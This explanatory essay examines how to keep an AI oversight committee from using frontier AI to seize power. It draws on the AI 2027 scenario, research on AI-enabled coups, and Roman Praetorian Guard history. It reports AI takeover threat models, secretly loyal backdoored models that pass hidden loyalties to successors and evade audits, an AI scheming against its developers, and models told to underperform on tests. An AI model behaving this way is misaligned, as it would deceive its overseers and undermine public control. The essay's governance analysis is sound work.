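# How to design an AI oversight body that its own members cannot use to seize power

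## What the oversight body would control and how its members could misuse it

An AI oversight body is a small group of people with formal power to decide how a developer trains, changes, uses or stops a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable systems at a given time. The body might be a company board, a government committee or a mixture of the two. Its job is to protect the public from dangerous AI and reckless developers, but its members could use their power over these systems for their own ends.

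Calls for outside restraint on AI companies grew louder in 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to step in. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". An institution that meets this demand needs real authority to refuse a developer. How much harm its members could do with that authority depends on what they control.

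### Where control over a frontier system lies

Companies that build the strongest AI systems use them internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, which means making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their best systems in-house, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. Outsiders then cannot see what the systems can do or what their owners use them for, and a few insiders could build up power unnoticed. Stix and colleagues add that many of these concerns would remain if a government merged the companies into its own project.

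Three things give people control inside such an organisation. One is the power to change the model spec, the written statement of how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it follows. Developers train their systems to comply with it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's own instructions come first, those of outside developers who build on the model second, and those of users last. Anthropic's equivalent for its model, Claude, is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which plays a crucial role in training and which the company calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. Even so, someone who rewrites the passage on whose orders count can change the allegiance of every copy of the next model, whereas human staff given a new rule by their manager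 might refuse to follow it.

Anthropic has tried to guard against misuse by its own leadership. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, points out that the company tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". However, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not specify who is in charge of amendments or who must approve them. Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since Anthropic will need to correct it. That is a reasonable view, but it means that whoever controls amendments could weaken or remove the clause against power grabs.

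Access to an unrestricted model is another route to control, and it bypasses the spec. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions with few such guardrails, which some employees can use. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, predicts that companies will restrict these versions more tightly as they grow more dangerous, while chief executives and heads of state demand exemptions, citing productivity or national security. In ordinary research, technical staff also often fine-tune models (train them a little more for some purpose), and any fine-tuning could produce a version that acts against the original spec.

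The last source of control is compute, the computing power that AI systems run on. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy, so the amount of compute limits how many copies can work at once. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if each copy computed as efficiently as a brain. Whoever allocates the compute decides what the copies work on, including whether they build the next model.

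An oversight body may have only some of these powers. Its authority has a large gap if it can veto changes to the spec but cannot see who uses the helpful-only model, or if it receives reports about the AI while company executives allocate the compute.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story and published with the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, gives a detailed picture of such a body. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company builds AI that surpasses human experts.

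In the story, researchers at OpenBrain find signs that their best AI system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times in October 2027. The White House is alarmed by both the AI and OpenBrain's power, so it expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust but back off after company employees protest.

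The committee's first big decision is a hard one. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise that would let the company carry on at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. (The story has a second ending, in which OpenBrain races on and its AI eventually kills everyone.)

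OpenBrain's slowdown lets DeepCent narrow the gap. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry, to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant compute from 20% to 50%, and the rival companies' leaders join the new power structure. A few of the people at the top now fantasise about taking over the world, though they give themselves more respectable reasons for it. An executive thinks it is necessary to act first because the President may soon order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, and the President tells himself that nobody voted for the chief executive.

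Nobody acts. Some have scruples, and others fear that their allies would get cold feet or that the AIs would betray them. The committee then writes down rules for itself:

- Every member must sign off on a change to the Spec. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.
- Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank orders from any single project leader.
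- AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models, apart from consumers' data. No member can then get superhuman help in plotting against the others without leaving a record.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the 2028 presidential election tests these rules. The AI could be the best campaign adviser in history, and the committee includes the President and several allies but few supporters of the opposing candidate. The logs are open, so nobody can take the AI's advice in secret. The members argue, then give both major parties the same access. The scenario attributes this partly to idealism and partly to an implicit threat of whistleblowing, since Congress, the courts and the public would react badly to a committee that picked the winner. The logs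 alone would not have been enough, because equal access also depends on the members disagreeing about who should win and on outside institutions still being able to punish them.

That second condition weakens as the AI spreads through government, industry and the military. The AI Futures Project concludes that the arrangement cannot last, because sooner or later the committee must either give up its power or use the AI to subvert democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members. It considers both outcomes plausible. The members had discussed whether they needed safeguards against a power-hungry committee, but mostly avoided answering. In its short summary, the AI Futures Project calls the episode "Committee takeover", even though the committee there uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world.

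*AI 2027* describes a committee with a membership, rules and a difficult decision to make, in enough detail for a reader to look for weaknesses. It is a story, so it isn't evidence that real officials would behave like the ones in it. The AI Futures Project states that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was accuracy. The group's later plan, *AI 2040*, recommends a different course. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises that plan as delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

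### Three ways AI makes seizing power easier

People have always needed the cooperation of others to take over a country. Between 1950 and 2010, military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, and each one needed soldiers who would obey or at least stand aside. Even an established dictator relies on troops, civil servants and workers. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence, and identifies three risk factors.

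**Loyalty to one leader.** If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, their designers can make them obey a single person. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's examples, a country facing a foreign threat rushes to deploy military robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a company builds AI engineers that obey any legal instruction, and management rejects further ethical limits because they would slow the work. The AI engineers will then follow legal instructions that could later enable a coup, such as building a hidden loyalty into the next model.

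A plotter might not need many such machines. The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* describes coups as depending on who people expect to win. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so a small force that looks victorious can win without much fighting. Davidson argues that if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% were designed to stay out of any constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. Designing AI systems to stay out of a crisis, which sounds like the safe default, could therefore help a coup succeed.

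**Secret loyalties.** A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve others. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds the condition that someone put it there intentionally. Secret loyalties are dangerous because AI systems can pass them on to their successors. A chief executive could tell obedient AI researchers to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could do the same to the next until one runs weapons or government offices. Inspecting a system when the military buys it may be too late, since a compromised AI could already have helped design it and prepare it for the tests.

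In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very difficult to slip such a loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed. Experiments have since come closer to doing so. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can already train simple versions into models with downloadable weights, and that auditors miss them if they can only question the model and read its answers. The paper also cites a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can favour one person's views, though the behaviour is far from a coup and may not have been planned.

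**Exclusive access.** Even without robots or hidden loyalties, a few people could gain AI abilities in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design that nobody else can match. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability. Access may also shrink within a company, because fewer human researchers would need the best model if AI did the research. The company's leaders could tell the model to underperform on tests so that outsiders underestimate its abilities.

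Each factor makes the others worse. An openly obedient AI workforce can install secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find.

All three factors require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, as Forethought acknowledges, and the first two also require governments and armies to rely on it heavily. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists reasons why power might stay spread out. Commercial competition could put similar systems in many hands, and the feedback loop in AI research might stall and let slower companies catch up. It is also possible to build AI that puts obeying the law above obeying any person. The risk depends heavily on whether auditors can find hidden loyalties as fast as others learn to hide them, which nobody yet knows. Forethought recommends acting without waiting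 to find out, through rules in model specs, audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of AI capabilities. It also advises against putting all frontier AI in one project unless other risks require it.

A more immediate worry is that an oversight body's members could be the people most likely to seize power. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* consists of AI executives and government officials, including the President, so it brings together many of these people and relies on them to watch each other.

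### Who takes the power, and from whom

Four different dangers tend to run together in discussions of this problem.

The simplest misuse is for one member to seize power alone. Forethought gives a fictional example in which the US government appoints an official, Nathan Reeves, in 2030 to run a single national AI project. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he has those systems build a secret loyalty to him into everything the project makes. Security tests don't detect the loyalty, because no outside organisation has AI good enough to find it. When the President moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. None of Reeves's colleagues had the right to read his instructions to the AI. If those instructions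 had been kept in open logs like the ones in *AI 2027*, somebody might have noticed what he was doing, at least while honest people were still reading them.

A faction is harder to stop, because it may include the people who are supposed to notice the misuse. In *AI 2027*, some insiders contemplate a plot that would take a handful of executives and members of the security team, which would normally investigate tampering. They would write hidden instructions into the Spec, and the AIs would work for the group while still claiming to obey the company and the government. Requiring every member to approve changes does little to stop a group that can change the AI without seeking approval.

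An oversight body could also entrench itself by extending its own term, powers or membership against the rules that created it. In the darker future that the AI Futures Project sketches, the committee keeps its hold on the AIs and ends democracy in practice, perhaps leaving elections in place while the AI manages public opinion. Full sign-off and open logs offer no protection against this, because the losers are all outside the body and everyone entitled to refuse or to read the logs gains from the change. Self-entrenchment could also start with a defensible argument. During the scenario's election campaign, the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. That may well be true, but it would still be true a year later, so a committee could keep using the argument to justify staying for as long as it wished.

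Regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees instead of the public, can happen without anyone breaking a rule. 80,000 Hours imagines an Oversight Council of officials and AI executives in charge of all American AI development. The leading company, Apex AI, holds only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the President proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a partner 60% of the compute behind US AI systems, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. Apex's systems are slanting the advice too subtly for weaker models to detect. Apex's executives could take over the council openly, but they don't need to, because the six independent members already base their votes on advice from Apex's systems.

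These dangers need different defences, and a defence against one can make another worse. A quick procedure for expelling members would help against someone like Reeves, but a faction could also use it to remove its critics. Filling every seat with people from outside the industry would reduce the company's votes, but members who know little about AI may rely even more on the company's advisers.

### The need to decide quickly and well

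A committee that could hardly do anything would be the hardest to misuse, but it would also be useless. In *AI 2027* the committee must act while years of research happen in weeks and a rival is two months behind. If it took six months to reach a decision, it would in practice be letting the developer continue. Speed matters for stopping the AI as well as for using it. The committee's 6–4 vote to slow down would have failed if it had required sign-off from every member, as the committee later did for changes to the Spec.

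Burdensome rules may also be abandoned. Forethought warns that overly cautious restrictions could greatly reduce productivity, which would make organisations less willing to adopt them and give a power-seeking leader a legitimate-sounding excuse to remove them. It therefore wants researchers to develop efficient safeguards early, before anyone is under pressure to drop them.

Competence is just as important. The fictional committee had to judge tests that suggested Agent-4 was thinking about deception and takeover but were known to give false alarms, and experts disagreed. Its vote gained time but did not settle the matter. The proof came after OpenBrain brought in several dozen outside researchers, who questioned isolated copies of Agent-4 and caught them contradicting one another. Members who cannot weigh such evidence will have to rely on someone else's assessment, which in the Apex story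 was the company's.

Stix and colleagues suggest that AI companies set up a board to oversee their internal systems and a separate deployment team to enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. With that support, the board could act faster and on better information than one that meets to read whatever the developer sends it. But it would have to trust the monitoring team, much as the executives in *AI 2027* had to trust their own security staff.

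## The guardian problem and the Praetorian Guard

An oversight body that has to trust its own security staff has the same problem rulers have always had with their soldiers. A guard strong enough to protect a ruler or a public is also strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, describes a trade-off between protection by the military and protection from the military. A ruler who weakens the army to guard against a coup also weakens it against rebels and foreign enemies.

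An AI oversight body faces the guardian problem in two ways. The public gives it enough power to stop a reckless developer, and its members could use that power against the public. The body also has its own guards, the engineers, security staff and AI systems that carry out its decisions, and they could disobey it or take its place.

### Strength and obedience

Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, writes that civilians want a military strong enough to do anything they ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. An oversight committee can fail on either count. It is too weak if a developer can ignore its orders, and if it trades its approval for favours, it is strong enough but no longer does what the public authorised.

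Older theories, by Samuel Huntington and Morris Janowitz, relied on the professionalism of officers to reconcile the two demands, and Feaver questioned whether that was still convincing. Almost thirty years later, in *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judged the earlier article "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". American experience since then had shown how much depends on norms, above all the norm that civilians have the right to be wrong. An officer who thinks the president is making a mistake can argue, but then has to obey.

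That norm would be hard to carry over to a new AI oversight body, which would have no such habits to draw on. Many of its members would be chosen because they know more about AI than voters or legislators do, and they may not easily accept that someone less informed can overrule them.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, challenge the assumption that a stronger guard is always more dangerous. A coup doesn't remove a country's enemies, so a general who overthrows the ruler must then defeat them too.

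Their model is a simple game. A ruler picks a general and decides how many troops and weapons to hand over. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is left in charge fights an outside threat. Four quantities settle the general's choice:

- *p* is the chance that a coup succeeds, which rises with the general's forces.
- *q* is the chance that the general's army then defeats the outside threat, which rises with its strength and falls with the size of the threat.
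- *b* is the value of the position the general keeps by staying loyal, on a scale where 0 is death or prison and 1 is ruling the country.
- *c* is the cost of attempting a coup.

Loyalty is worth *qb* to the general, and a coup is worth *qp* − *c*. The general therefore rebels only if *q*(*p* − *b*) > *c*.

A large threat makes *q* small, which can keep the general loyal. Suppose *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs, and the general's forces are four times as strong as the ruler's own guards, so that a coup would succeed 80% of the time. If the outside enemy is only as strong as those guards, the army would also beat it 80% of the time. The left side is then 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, which exceeds *c*, so the general rebels. If the enemy is four times as strong as the guards, the army would beat it only half the time. The left side then falls to 0.275,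 which is below *c*, so the general stays loyal.

In this version of the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always limit the army's strength enough to keep the general loyal, even if that leaves the army weaker than it should be, so no coups happen. Coups return when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small will keep the army too weak to meet a large one, while a ruler who thinks it is probably large will give the general enough force to rebel if it turns out to be small. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats causes coups, not the threats themselves.

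An AI oversight body would usually know more than the public about how dangerous a new system is and how close rival developers are to catching up. In *AI 2027*, the belief that DeepCent was two months behind influenced everything the committee did, and the public had no way to check it. This difference in knowledge is a reason for somebody outside the body, such as a legislature with its own technical staff, to examine the threats the body cites when it asks for more power.

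The model also gives a reason not to fill the seats with people too weak to be a threat, since the ruler does best by appointing the most competent general available and limiting the general's resources. As a test, McMahon and Slantchev followed 27 members of Saddam Hussein's high command from the last two years of the Iran–Iraq War. Nineteen kept their posts or were promoted after the war, when a dictator afraid of capable generals might have purged them. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers one regime and the fate of four of the men is unknown.

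The model ends after a single fight, which matters for AI. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that if a threat suddenly disappeared, the ruler would be left with a powerful army and nothing to keep it loyal. An AI race could end similarly. If one project pulled so far ahead that no rival could catch it, its oversight body would keep all the powers it had gained during the race, and the body's members would have lost a strong reason to stick together.

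Guards can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers may let an uprising succeed, and that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact. In Paine's account, such an army will fight for its ruler only when outsiders threaten the whole elite. An oversight body could similarly fail the public by never using its veto if its members expected to prosper whatever the developer did.

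### Who guards the last guardian?

A second guard can watch an untrustworthy first one, but then somebody has to watch the second. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture by the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), takes up this regress. Its title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because the guards were no more trustworthy. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right about everybody, the chain of guardians either goes on for ever or stops at someone nobody watches.

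Hurwicz distinguishes the game that rule-makers want people to play from the "true game", in which people can also cheat. Economists sometimes call an arrangement self-enforcing if no player can do better by changing strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium). Hurwicz objects that this usually counts only legal moves. A player who can't gain from another legal move may still gain a great deal from an illegal one, so the rules hold only if something makes cheating less attractive than complying. The same is true of an AI committee's voting rule, because a member who can secretly retrain the model can bypass the vote.

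Hurwicz sees several ways to end the chain:

- A physical device can do the guarding, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit.
- Some people are honest and also have the power or standing to correct others. Hurwicz calls them intervenors and thinks they are perhaps rare but do exist.
- Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, which gives those officials a reason to control the people below them.
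- Ambition can do the work of honesty. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until judicial officials with careers to advance set up a sting operation.
- Guards can watch each other in a circle. With three guards, the first protects the treasure under the eye of the second, the third keeps watch on the second, and the first also checks on the third.

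Guardians therefore don't need a last guardian whom nobody watches, because they can watch each other in a circle. But Hurwicz's circle works only if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, and his three guards could also agree to share the treasure. The open logs in *AI 2027* create a similar circle with the same weakness.

Voters are much harder to bring into such a deal, so it is better for the chain of guardians to end with them. Hurwicz assumes that they vote freely, but they also need to know roughly what the officials have done. An oversight body that kept its use of AI secret, or used AI to steer public opinion, would keep voters from checking its power. Physical devices have a different weakness, because whoever installs them may keep a way around them.

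Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* applies the problem to people who direct a very advanced AI and might be tempted to misuse it. It warns anyone who proposes oversight to think hard about the same temptation in the overseers. It suggests that the AI should carry out a task only if both the programmers and the overseers agree, and that this must hold in practice as well as on paper. If the overseers could rebuild the technology within a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' right to refuse would do little to stop them.

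### Three centuries of the Praetorian Guard

Rome's Praetorian Guard protected the emperors for more than three hundred years and killed several of them. Augustus, the first emperor, kept it as a security force after defeating Mark Antony at Actium in 31 BC. *The Role and Character of the Praetorian Guard and the Praetorian Prefecture* (Kerr, 1991) puts its strength at nine cohorts of 500 men, though historians dispute both figures.

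Augustus knew that a force like the Praetorian Guard was dangerous, or at least that senators would think so. He kept only three cohorts in Rome at a time and housed the rest in nearby towns, so disloyalty in one was unlikely to spread to the others. A separate bodyguard of Germans, who had no political ties in the city, gave him some protection against the Praetorians themselves. Modern statistical findings on such second forces are mixed, although *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* reports that coups succeed less often against rulers who have them. At first the Guard had no overall commander, and each cohort was under its own tribune, a senior officer. Praetorians also had better pay and shorter service than ordinary legionaries, which gave them a stake in the regime.

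In 2 BC Augustus put two prefects in command of the Guard. Both were equestrians, the order below the senators, which excluded them as rivals for the throne. Historians have often taken the pairing as another safeguard, with each prefect checking the other. Kerr doubts this, because by the time Augustus died in AD 14 there was only one prefect, Lucius Seius Strabo. Kerr thinks the double command may have had more to do with a plan for Augustus's two grandsons to rule jointly. No rule required the second post to be filled. Strabo's son Sejanus soon joined him as prefect, and when Strabo left to govern Egypt in AD 15, Sejanus commanded the Guard alone.

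In about AD 20, Sejanus moved all nine cohorts into a single camp on the edge of Rome, with the emperor Tiberius's permission. The historian Tacitus has Sejanus argue that a concentrated Guard would frighten the population more easily. Kerr thinks that better discipline and efficiency probably decided the matter. Sejanus also replaced officers suspected of disloyalty with men he had vetted. These changes removed two of Augustus's safeguards, the scattered cohorts and the independence of their officers, without anyone breaking a rule. Both safeguards had depended on the emperor wanting to keep them, and Tiberius trusted Sejanus.

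By AD 31 Tiberius no longer trusted Sejanus, the Guard's prefect, but many people thought the Guard was loyal to Sejanus, so the emperor had to prepare in secret. According to the historian Cassius Dio, Tiberius appointed a new prefect, Macro, who sent the guardsmen back to their camp with a promise of money. The city's night watch then surrounded the Senate while the senators heard a letter from Tiberius denouncing Sejanus. They condemned him the same day. A second force outside Sejanus's control had saved the emperor, but the Guard's camp stayed where it was.

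**The choice of Claudius.** Ten years later, in AD 41, conspirators who included several Praetorian officers murdered the emperor Caligula. His German bodyguard arrived too late to save him and, according to the biographer Suetonius, killed some of the assassins and some harmless senators. Many senators hoped to restore the Republic. Ordinary guardsmen saw no future in a state without an emperor, so they took Caligula's uncle Claudius to their camp, where he promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, fifteen times what Augustus had left each guardsman in his will. The Senate had the urban cohorts, the soldiers who policed Rome, but the historian Josephus reports that they soon deserted to Claudius.

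The division between the officers and their men had not protected anyone, because the men could act without the officers. The German bodyguard could avenge an emperor but could not choose the next one. Kerr argues that from then on a new emperor had to seek the Guard's approval.

Money secured the Guard's loyalty only as long as each emperor could afford to pay and was willing to. In AD 68 the prefect Nymphidius Sabinus turned the Guard against Nero by promising it a huge sum in the name of Galba, a provincial governor. The Guard had two prefects at the time, but according to Plutarch's biography of Galba, Nymphidius ordered the other, Tigellinus, to give up his sword. Nymphidius then tried to become emperor himself, and the guardsmen killed him in their barracks. Galba refused to pay what Nymphidius had promised and, according to Suetonius, also dismissed the German bodyguard. In January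 69 the Praetorians replaced Galba with a rival, Otho.

### The loyal years

These episodes make the Guard look worse than its full record does. A review of *The Praetorian Guard*, Sandra Bingham's 2013 history, calls the Guard's reputation for making emperors and selling its loyalty "ill deserved". Kerr counts a century of loyalty between Actium and AD 69, interrupted by a few incidents. In AD 14, a detachment of at most 1,500 Praetorians helped put down a mutiny by an army more than ten times as large. Kerr also attributes the failure of two conspiracies, in 48 and 65, largely to the Guard's loyalty, although some of its officers joined the second. The century after 69 was calmer still, although in 97 guardsmen forced the emperor Nerva to hand over the murderers of his predecessor. Ancient historians recorded the murders but had little reason to record the Guard's routine service.

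However, a guard can pass Feaver's test of obedience and still harm the public by obeying a tyrant. Under Tiberius, the Guard imprisoned, tortured and killed members of the emperor's family. On Tiberius's orders, a centurion beat Agrippina, the widow of his adopted son, so badly that she lost an eye.

### The auction and the end of the Guard

In March 193 guardsmen murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline, and then offered the throne to the highest bidder. Guy de la Bédoyère, in *The Praetorian Guard*, describes how a senator, Didius Julianus, bid at the Praetorian camp against Sulpicianus, the prefect of the city. Dio, who was in Rome at the time, called it "a most disgraceful business". By Dio's account, Sulpicianus had offered each guardsman 20,000 sesterces when Julianus won by bidding 25,000.

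The sum was not so unusual. According to the *Historia Augusta*, a collection of imperial biographies, Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus had promised 20,000 a man at their peaceful accession in 161. But this time there was no agreed successor, so the soldiers could put the throne up for sale. The Guard was also the strongest force in the city, so nobody in Rome could stop them.

The frontier legions could not prevent the sale either, but they could reverse it. Septimius Severus marched on Rome from the Danube, and Julianus was dead about two months after buying the throne. World History Encyclopedia's *Praetorian Guard* recounts that Severus replaced the most notorious guardsmen with loyal legionaries from the Danube armies. Severus could now trust the Guard, but the office of prefect was as dangerous as before. In 217 the prefect Macrinus had Severus's son Caracalla assassinated and took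 the throne. Macrinus was an equestrian, and Augustus's bar on men of that rank, which rested only on custom, failed after two centuries.

Constantine disbanded the Guard in 312, after defeating Maxentius, a rival it had supported. According to a review of de la Bédoyère's book in The Spectator Australia, Constantine also demolished most of its barracks. Both Severus and Constantine could discipline the Guard because they arrived with a larger army, so this remedy is available only to someone who already has one. Constantine and his successors still faced the dilemma because they needed bodyguards too. The office of prefect survived him, but as a post in regional administration.

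Most of the Roman safeguards were choices by one emperor that the next could undo. The counterweights that worked, in AD 31 and 193, were separate forces with their own commanders. An AI oversight body has no obvious equivalent to the Danube legions. If it controls all of the most capable AI, nobody outside it has a comparable force to reverse its actions.

### Whether AI makes the problem worse

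Everyone who took power with the Guard's help had to win over thousands of armed men. The argument that AI makes the guardian problem worse starts from this need for their support and has four steps.

1. **Seizing power has required many people to cooperate.** Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups that draws on interviews in Ghana, treats a coup as a coordination game, meaning a situation in which each person wants to do what the others do. Soldiers on both sides generally want to avoid killing each other, so they back whichever side they expect the others to back. Plotters therefore try to seize the radio station early and announce that they have already won. If enough soldiers believe the announcement, it comes true.

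2. **This gives people a chance to refuse.** If plotters depend on expectations, one visible act of defiance can ruin them. In Spain in 1981 King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to condemn a coup that was under way, and by the next day it had collapsed. Officials and engineers can resist more quietly, by working slowly, resigning or telling a journalist.

3. **Obedient AI could replace those people.** As Forethought warns, designers could make AI soldiers and officials obey one person. Such systems would not need to guess which side was winning, and they would not ask for 15,000 sesterces each.

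4. **Safeguards that rely on refusal would then weaken.** A vote, a fixed term or a court order has force because people act on it. If members lose a vote and the AI obeys them anyway, the result of the vote changes nothing.

McMahon and Slantchev's inequality gives a rough idea of the effect. Obedient AI would raise *p*, the chance of success, and lower *c*, the cost of trying, since fewer accomplices means less risk of exposure. In the earlier example, lowering *c* from 0.30 to 0.20 would make the general rebel even when facing the stronger enemy.

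Rome complicates the argument because the Guard's freedom to refuse orders was both a danger and a safeguard. It let guardsmen auction the throne to Julianus, but it also let them abandon Nero. A perfectly obedient guard would have done neither. With obedient AI, the guard's own ambitions are less of a concern, but it matters much more who commands it.

One of three serious objections is that the third step assumes AI will obey any order, when developers can train it to refuse unlawful ones. If that training held, every copy would act like a soldier who refuses to join a coup. But the people who control the training may also want to remove this safeguard.

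Another objection is that AI leaves a record. Caligula's assassins could plan in private conversations, but a member who wants AI to help with a plot has to give it instructions, and the system can store every word. Complete logs could make a conspiracy harder than it was in Rome, but only if the people reading them understand them and can act on them. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that checks on an authority depend on the overseers' ability to understand what it does. The various checks can work separately when the gap in ability is moderate, as between a legislature and a central bank, but an extreme gap weakens them together because they all need the same understanding. Rost is writing about a superintelligent AI that holds governing authority, but a committee would have a similar advantage over outsiders if its logs were so long and technical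 that only its own AI could interpret them.

The last objection, and for now the strongest, is that controlling AI does not yet bring control of physical force. People still staff the armies, police and power stations, and repair the data centres. If one member of an oversight body seized its AI systems in 2026, the police could arrest that member and technicians could cut the electricity. Until AI controls weapons and essential infrastructure, anyone who wants to rule a country needs human allies and so still faces Singh's coordination problem.

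This protection may fade gradually, with no clear end point, as armies and utilities hand more tasks to AI. It is also weaker against a body that acts within its formal authority. Soldiers who would refuse to join a coup may well carry out an emergency order from a lawful committee, especially if the committee says a rival country is about to overtake theirs. The body's designers could therefore regularly ask how many people outside it would still have to cooperate for a seizure of power to succeed, and whether those people would recognise the seizure in time to refuse.

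## Regulatory capture: when overseers come to serve the overseen

Regulatory capture of an AI oversight body happens when its members, over several years, come to judge every question as the developer would. People outside the body are less likely to notice this than a sudden seizure of power, which they might recognise in time to refuse to cooperate. Scholars have studied capture since at least the 1950s, mostly in American industries such as railways, broadcasting and oil. They agree that it happens but disagree about how common and how harmful it is.

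### Capture, bribery and honest agreement

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture strictly, as regulation that the regulated industry, by its own "intent and action", has turned "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own. One lenient decision is therefore not capture, and neither is a rule that happens to profit a company, since legislators may have written it for good reasons or by mistake. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, uses a much broader definition that covers any process by which special interests affect what a state does. That would include ordinary lobbying, so the strict definition is more useful for judging an oversight body.

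Bribery can produce capture, but an official who takes one bribe for one permit commits a crime without changing how the agency treats the industry. Capture also often happens without bribes. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter think that outright purchases of influence are probably exceptional in the United States and that unspoken exchanges, such as leniency now for a job later, are more typical.

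Honest agreement with a developer is hard to tell apart from capture because the votes look the same. A member who studies the evidence and sides with the developer is doing the job properly if different evidence would have changed their vote. Outsiders can't see that directly, but they can look at the body's record over many decisions and at whether later events supported those that favored the developer.

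Capture also differs from seizure, in which members use the AI to take power the public never gave them. Captured members let the developer make decisions the public entrusted to them, and they may do so while keeping their seats, following every procedure and believing they are doing their jobs well.

All of this assumes that someone can define the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests a workable standard, which is the intent of the laws that elected representatives have passed. An AI oversight body's founding charter could serve as a similar standard if it is specific enough for an outsider to show that the body has departed from it.

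### Why a small industry can outweigh a large public

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though it became the best-known statement of the idea.

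Stigler's argument depends on how gains and losses are spread. American limits on oil imports cost the public at least $5 billion a year at the time, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people. Few would study oil policy for a chance of saving $25, but a refiner with millions at stake had good reason to hire lobbyists. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the limits in a direct and informed vote. Instead, they elected representatives to decide hundreds of questions, most of which any given voter knew little about. A representative who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded opponents and get little thanks from anyone else.

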